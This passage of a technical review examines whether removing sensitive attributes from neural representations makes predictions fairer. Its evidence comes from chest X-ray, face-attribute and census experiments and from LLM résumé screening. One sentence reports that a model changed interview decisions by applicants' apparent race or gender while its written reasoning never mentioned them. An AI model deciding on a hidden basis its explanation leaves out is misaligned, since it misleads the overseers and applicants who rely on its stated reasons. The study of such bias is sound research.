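| Older woman, younger man | 4% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.90 | 0.77 |

On a balanced test set, the erased score would have an AUROC of 0.87, still below the original score's 0.90. Erasure introduced a bias against calling men older into a score that had no gender bias. By the same formula, fitting the eraser on balanced data would avoid the shift, because $\beta$ would then be zero.

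He and colleagues propose a variant called *task-conditional LEACE* (TC-LEACE), which removes only the within-label covariances $c_1$ and $c_0$. In the notation used earlier for LEACE,

$$r(z)=z-W^{+}P_C\,W(z-\mu)$$

where $P_C$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions $Wc_1$ and $Wc_0$. Fitting it requires people for whom both age group and gender are known, but afterwards the same map works for everyone without labels. It removes up to two directions, compared with one for LEACE, and deliberately leaves the gender difference that follows from age.

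### A test on chest X-rays

The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment because doctors use it to drain the air. Of the 1,423 X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. The association was 0.77, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

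He and colleagues took representations from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays. They fitted the erasers and trained the attackers on different patients, and tested on a third group. For most attacks, they tried both a linear classifier and a neural network and used the one that did better on validation data:

| AUROC for | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
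| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE passed two common privacy checks, but an attacker still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. In the first check, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as it must. In the second, the attack on all patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. An audit of all patients would also have ranked TC-LEACE as leakier than LEACE, although the two methods leaked almost the same amount among patients with the same diagnosis.

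TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the linear classifier's loss. As the theory predicts, most of LEACE's loss (73%) came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. The linear classifier detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones before LEACE, but less easily afterwards. TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on X-rays without tubes (0.854 against 0.808), so preserving the tube as a shortcut does not fully explain its advantage.

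Part of the leakage after LEACE came from estimation error. To isolate the part expected from the proof, the researchers fitted the erasers on the same representations they attacked. The linear attacker then scored 0.530 among patients with a pneumothorax and 0.564 among the others after LEACE, compared with 0.483 and 0.502 after TC-LEACE.

Another defence subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, which requires knowing each patient's tube status. For three pretrained networks, this made tube status easier to infer, raising a neural network attacker's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no removal. The subtraction also removes the difference due to the diagnosis, and an attacker who knows the diagnosis can exploit the resulting shift.

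The experiment covers one hospital and one pair of labels. Only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so TC-LEACE had few examples for estimating one of its two directions. With the other two networks, it saved about as much accuracy, but its conditional leakage was about 0.02 higher than LEACE's.

### Results for 85 pairs of face attributes

He and colleagues then tested 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. The association between the two ranged from 0 to 0.68 and was strongest for smiling and high cheekbones. The representations came from four general-purpose image networks.

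LEACE offered little protection against nonlinear attackers. Among people with the same task label, the average AUROC for the hidden attribute was still between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the network. LEACE had removed less than a tenth of the conditional leakage. Honest users with neural networks also lost almost no accuracy. LEACE mainly hindered linear classifiers, whether honest users or attackers used them.

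The formula predicted the linear classifiers' loss on mixed pairs to within about 0.003 on average, using only measurements taken before erasure. Developers can therefore estimate this loss before they erase anything.

TC-LEACE helped mainly where the association was strong. Among the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, it avoided about two-thirds of LEACE's loss on mixed pairs. It made almost no difference in the middle third and did very slightly worse in the weakest third. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its conditional leakage was slightly lower than LEACE's.

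### Which target suits which purpose

Global removal is suitable when the recipient should not learn gender even indirectly, or when men and women must be selected at equal rates. Developers then have to accept the loss of accuracy, and a recipient who already knows people's ages may still recover their gender.

Within-label removal suits representations shared for a specific task, such as diagnosis, since the recipient is entitled to whatever the task label reveals. It matches equalized odds and avoids the artificial shift between men and women when the correlation may not hold in later use. It needs enough examples of every combination of label and attribute. If the association is weak, the choice of method matters little, and ordinary LEACE is simpler.

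Neither linear version is enough to protect the attribute from an attacker with a neural network. He et al. offer no nonlinear method with a within-label target and instead suggest access restrictions and data-use agreements. The adversarial method BR-Net has a similar target and uses a nonlinear classifier, but it retrains the encoder, so it cannot be applied to stored representations.

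## Does removal make predictions fairer?

Predictions may be no fairer even when a probe can no longer detect gender in a representation. R-LACE hid gender from linear probes in a BERT model trained to recognise professions, but it barely narrowed the gap in true positive rate (TPR). BR-Net, by contrast, roughly halved the performance gap between skin shades, although most of the measured dependence on skin shade remained.

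### What a low probe score guarantees

Full independence from gender guarantees demographic parity for any later classifier, and incomplete removal still limits the difference in selection rates. Let $q$ be the accuracy of the best possible probe for gender, averaged over men and women. Then for every later classifier,

$$\big|\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=1\}-\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=0\}\big|\le 2q-1$$

This holds because the classifier's own decisions can serve as a probe. If a site admits 71% of the men and 29% of the women, guessing "man" for everyone admitted and "woman" for everyone else is right for 71% of the men and 71% of the women. So if the best probe is right 55% of the time, the admission rates cannot differ by more than 10 percentage points. But $q$ is defined for the best possible probe, and researchers only know how accurate the probes they tried were.

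The limit covers selection rates, not errors, so it ensures neither equalized odds nor good accuracy for the group with the least accurate predictions. On the thousand faces, requiring equal selection rates lowers the best accuracy of a model with the 75% skin cue from 75% for each gender to 62% overall. Accuracy can then be 62% for each gender, or 75% for women and 50% for men, so neither group's accuracy improves.

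Critics call this "levelling down", or equality achieved by making the better-off group worse off. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) therefore recommends different goals for different uses. When a hospital allocates a fixed number of intensive care beds, giving one patient a bed denies it to another, so equal performance across groups matters. For diagnosis, the paper suggests making performance in the worst-served group as high as possible, which it calls max-min fairness.

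### Why removal cannot help on familiar data

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked when removal can make a model more accurate for a group. They divide an image into features caused by the disease, $X_Z$, and features caused by the sensitive attribute, $X_A$. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_Z$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if $X_A$ does not help predict the label $Y$ once $X_Z$ is known:

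$$Y\perp X_A\mid X_Z$$

A dataset can fail to meet this condition in three ways. In a presentation disparity, the disease looks different in one group, perhaps because doctors diagnose that group later. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group. In an annotation disparity, doctors label the same disease differently in different groups. Jones and colleagues assume that these differences are spurious, though they accept that some are medical facts that a model should use.

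Removal should then meet two requirements. It is *effective* if an ordinary representation $R_0$ would have encoded the attribute $A$ in the training data and the new representation $R$ does not. It is *harmless* if $R$ keeps everything that the image reveals about the label in the test data:

$$I_{\text{train}}(A;R_0)>I_{\text{train}}(A;R)=0,\qquad I_{\text{test}}(Y;R)=I_{\text{test}}(Y;X_Z,X_A)$$

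The proof that removal cannot meet both requirements on familiar data has three steps:

1. Assume that ordinary training encodes only features that help predict the label. It then encodes the attribute only if $X_A$ helps, so removal can be effective only if the training data are biased.
2. A representation that is independent of the attribute cannot use $X_A$, so removal is harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
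3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

The second step is too strong, because the code for whether a person fits the majority pattern is computed from both age and gender but is independent of gender. The conclusion still holds, for a different reason. If $R$ keeps all the information about the label, a classifier can compute the best possible prediction from it. Since $R$ is independent of the attribute, so is that prediction, and a network that encoded only the information needed for the prediction would have contained no information about the attribute to remove.

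The first step is more doubtful in practice, because networks often encode attributes that do not help them make predictions. In the experiments by Glocker and colleagues, even a network trained only on everyday photographs encoded race. Jones and colleagues accept that a network with too little data might rely on an irrelevant attribute, and that removing the attribute could then help by restricting what the network learns. They doubt this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

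### Tests with known biases

To test the theory, Jones and colleagues used five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set by changing half of the sick patients in one group. Depending on the attribute, this group was women, non-White patients, patients over 60 or patients with darker skin. The researchers compared ordinary training with the adversarial method from *Learning Not to Learn* and with a second adversarial method that removes the attribute within each label. They trained 660 networks in total and always tested on original data:

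| Change to half of the group's sick patients | Kind of disparity | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Zero or negative for both groups, in all 11 combinations |
| Blurred their images | Presentation | Better for the affected group if the attribute is easy to detect |
| Deleted them | Prevalence | Little benefit |
| Labelled them healthy | Annotation | Little benefit |

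The results also depended on how accurately a network could predict the attribute from the images. Across the three kinds of bias, when the attribute was easy to detect, removal raised accuracy for the affected group and left the other group about the same. When it was hard to detect, removal substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of a hard-to-detect attribute overlap more with the signs of disease, so removing the attribute also damages the information about disease.

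Removal sometimes lowered accuracy even with the unaltered training data, where the theory predicts nothing to remove. Either those data contained biases of their own, or adversarial training reduced accuracy in a way the theory doesn't account for. The biases added to the data were also artificial, and real ones probably occur in combination.

### Why studies within one hospital disagree

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a more favourable picture of removal. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using six training methods and four attributes. They compared how often the networks made the more dangerous kind of error, missing a disease or calling a sick patient healthy, in different groups. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100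 reached 30 percentage points in some cases.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising X-rays with no finding, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. This does not prove that encoding causes the gaps, because the networks differed in their training settings, which could affect both. But some networks trained with removal or with Group DRO closed a 20-point age gap in detecting enlarged hearts, with about the same overall AUROC.

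Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical datasets, using ordinary training and ten other methods, three of them adversarial. None of the ten was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUROC, worst-group AUROC or the AUROC gap between groups. Their statistical test compares the methods' ranks across datasets and corrects for multiple comparisons, so it could miss a modest benefit.

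The choice of measure can explain much of the disagreement. If removal shifts every score in one group by the same amount, that group's error rates at a fixed cut-off change, but the ranking of its patients does not. The gap in error rates can therefore close while each group's AUROC stays the same. Using a separate cut-off for each group could also close the gap without changing AUROC.

Such a shift also changes what a score means, so a score of 0.7 may correspond to a higher risk in one group than in the other. Among networks trained to recognise X-rays with no finding, Yang and colleagues found that those with smaller error gaps between groups had larger gaps in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

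The benchmark by Tan and colleagues shows how far the measures can diverge on a single dataset. These are their results for detecting malignant skin lesions, with age as the attribute. LAFTR is adversarial, MCDP penalizes differences in predictions between groups, and FSCL draws together the representations of people with the same label across groups. All scores are out of 100:

| Measure | Ordinary training | LAFTR | MCDP | FSCL |
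|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, worst-served group | 84.7 | 81.7 | 80.3 | 85.9 |
| Equalized odds | 86.8 | 93.3 | 99.5 | 84.6 |
| Demographic parity | 81.5 | 91.0 | 99.6 | 77.6 |

MCDP is the fairest method and FSCL the least fair by the two parity measures, but the order is reversed when the methods are ranked by their performance on the worst-served patients. Parity is easy to achieve on these data, since 86% of the lesions are benign and a model that classified every lesion as benign would score 100 on both parity measures. On another set of skin images, LAFTR raised the worst-served group's AUROC from 88.4 to 89.7, so removal does not always harm that group.

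Tuning also affects fairness. When Zong and colleagues chose among ordinarily trained networks by the worst-served group's AUROC instead of the overall AUROC, results for that group improved significantly, without a significant loss overall. A removal method can therefore look better than ordinary training merely because its developers chose its settings with fairness in mind. Developers can also adjust how much is removed. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) treats the number of erased directions as a way to trade accuracy for fairness. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) trains models with adversarial removal and selects from those with the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness.

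### New hospitals

Fairness at one hospital does not reliably predict fairness at another. Yang and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals and compared the fairness gaps with those at the original hospital. For gaps between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.98. For gaps between groups defined by both sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, and weak in three more.

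A network can become unfair when applied to data from another hospital, because its errors increase more for one group. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

The best evidence for removal in medical imaging comes from a test by Yang and colleagues. They chose networks using only data from the original hospital, then measured the fairness gaps in 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Networks whose representations contained the least information about the attribute had smaller gaps on average than networks chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, gradient reversal came closest to the fairest network available in each case.

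The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate how certain this result is. A rank test on 42 cases per method cannot produce a p-value that small, so the test apparently used the 1,000 random resamples of those cases. The outcome measured was the gap between groups, which can shrink through levelling down, although the researchers excluded networks whose overall AUROC was much lower than that of the best ordinary one. The result and Jones and colleagues' claim that removal seldom raises accuracy can therefore both be true.

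Success on standard tests of spurious correlation is weaker evidence that removal makes predictions fairer. Tan and colleagues found that several methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, where the test set breaks the link between bird and background. They found such gains harder to achieve on images of people, and LAFTR hardly changed the results even on Waterbirds.

### New tasks

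Removal is supposed to let one team clean a representation so that others can use it for any purpose without checking each model's fairness. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* with a benchmark called TransFair. The sensitive attribute is sex in the benchmark's Californian census records and being over 60 in its hospital records. They trained five removal methods with labels for one task, then fitted new classifiers for that task and four others.

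The methods did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the original task and worse on the rest. On weakly related hospital tasks, some classifiers trained on treated representations had a larger gap in selection rates between age groups than a classifier trained on untreated data. On one such task, whose labels matched those of the original task only half the time, the gap was 20 percentage points with untreated data and larger with some treated representations.

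This does not contradict the guarantee of demographic parity, because the representations were not fully independent of age. Suppose a condition affects 60% of older and 40% of younger patients. A perfect classifier's selection rates would differ by 20 points. Suppose also that removal has deleted everything else useful for this task and left only a trace of age that indicates the right group 80% of the time. The most accurate classifier then predicts the condition for everyone whose trace indicates "older", which is 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones. The difference is now 60 points, which is the limit $2q-1$ for a probe that is right 80% of the time.

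The new tasks were not impossible, because FARE, one of the methods, reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness when Pouget and colleagues trained it directly on each one. Training FARE to preserve the original data in general, instead of one task's label, improved results on weakly related tasks but worsened them on closely related ones. The study measured only demographic parity and used two datasets, both tables of records, so results could differ for images or for fairness measures based on error rates.

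### Language models that screen job applicants

Researchers can change only the name on a résumé, which makes race and gender irrelevant to the hiring decision by design. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used this method to test whether language models treat otherwise identical applicants differently. Karvonen and Marks gave the models real IT résumés with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

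With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

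Karvonen and Marks then changed the internal representations of four open models:

1. Run artificial decision scenarios through the model, and average its representations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u_d$ for race and another for gender.
3. Find the midpoint $b_d$ between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
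4. While the model reads a résumé, move every representation $v$ to the midpoint in both directions:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle v,u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,u_d$$

After removal, the difference in interview rates was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Removal also worked when a résumé had no revealing name but mentioned a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the directions using other signals.

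As written, the formula removes a rescaled version of the difference between the two groups' averages, not the difference itself, so it does not make the averages equal. Even a linear probe may therefore still detect the sensitive attribute. The evidence that the formula works is that the decisions changed. This is the opposite of the case where the probe score is low but the outcome is no fairer.

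Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. These changes are small, but MMLU does not measure hiring decisions. Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The experiment had no record of which applicants were qualified, so it shows that the models treated identical résumés more equally but not whether they selected better applicants.

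Later work supports the finding of bias more clearly than it supports removal as a remedy. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias, using 24,024 pairs of applications per model, and 13 models for gender bias. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour female names, and only one model favoured White-sounding names.

Evidence is mixed on whether directions found for one kind of decision also work for others. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Nguyen and Tan identified the part of the representation that encodes race in university admissions and neutralized it in hiring decisions. This reduced a measure of bias by 63% in a small Gemma model but failed in Llama 3.2. They conclude that representations of race are specific to the kind of decision. Karvonen and Marks used larger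 models and found the directions in a different way, and either difference could explain their better results.

Removal failed more clearly in an experiment with models that recommend products or content. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) suppressed a gender direction in five layers of two Qwen models. This reduced measured internal bias by a factor of three to eight, but no single intervention reduced both internal bias and bias in the recommendations. In some conditions, the recommendations became more biased.

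Equal treatment can also differ from ignoring the attribute. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models told to disregard race and gender with the same models given prompts that omitted this information. The instructions reduced bias but moved the answers further from those the models gave without the information. In some cases, a bias in favour of a group became a bias against it. Researchers could test removal the same way, by checking whether the altered model decides as it would have without the information.

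### An experiment that could decide

No study so far has compared removal with its main rivals under the same tuning, on real changes of hospital, with measures that can detect levelling down. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. Start from one pretrained network and train it on X-rays from one hospital, using the original data and versions with each of the three known biases.
2. Compare ordinary training, balancing, last-layer retraining, removal across the whole dataset and removal within each label. Try the same number of settings for each, and choose among them by the same rule, using only data from the first hospital.
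3. Vary the strength of removal, and add a control that removes a similar amount of information unrelated to the attribute.
4. Test at the first hospital and at several others, with diagnoses confirmed by CT scans or later follow-up, so that biased labels do not distort the results.
5. For each group, report error rates at a cut-off fixed in advance, AUROC and calibration, along with the accuracy of new nonlinear probes.

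If encoding itself causes unfairness, errors in the worst-served group at new hospitals should fall steadily as removal gets stronger, and fall further than they do with balancing or last-layer retraining. If Jones and colleagues are right, removal will not improve accuracy at the first hospital, and at other hospitals it will help mainly when the disease looks different across groups and the attribute is easy to detect. If the control narrows the gaps as much as removal does, the benefit comes from restricting the network, not from hiding the attribute. If last-layer retraining protects the worst-served group as well as removal does while probes can still detect the attribute, fairness alone is not a reason to remove it.
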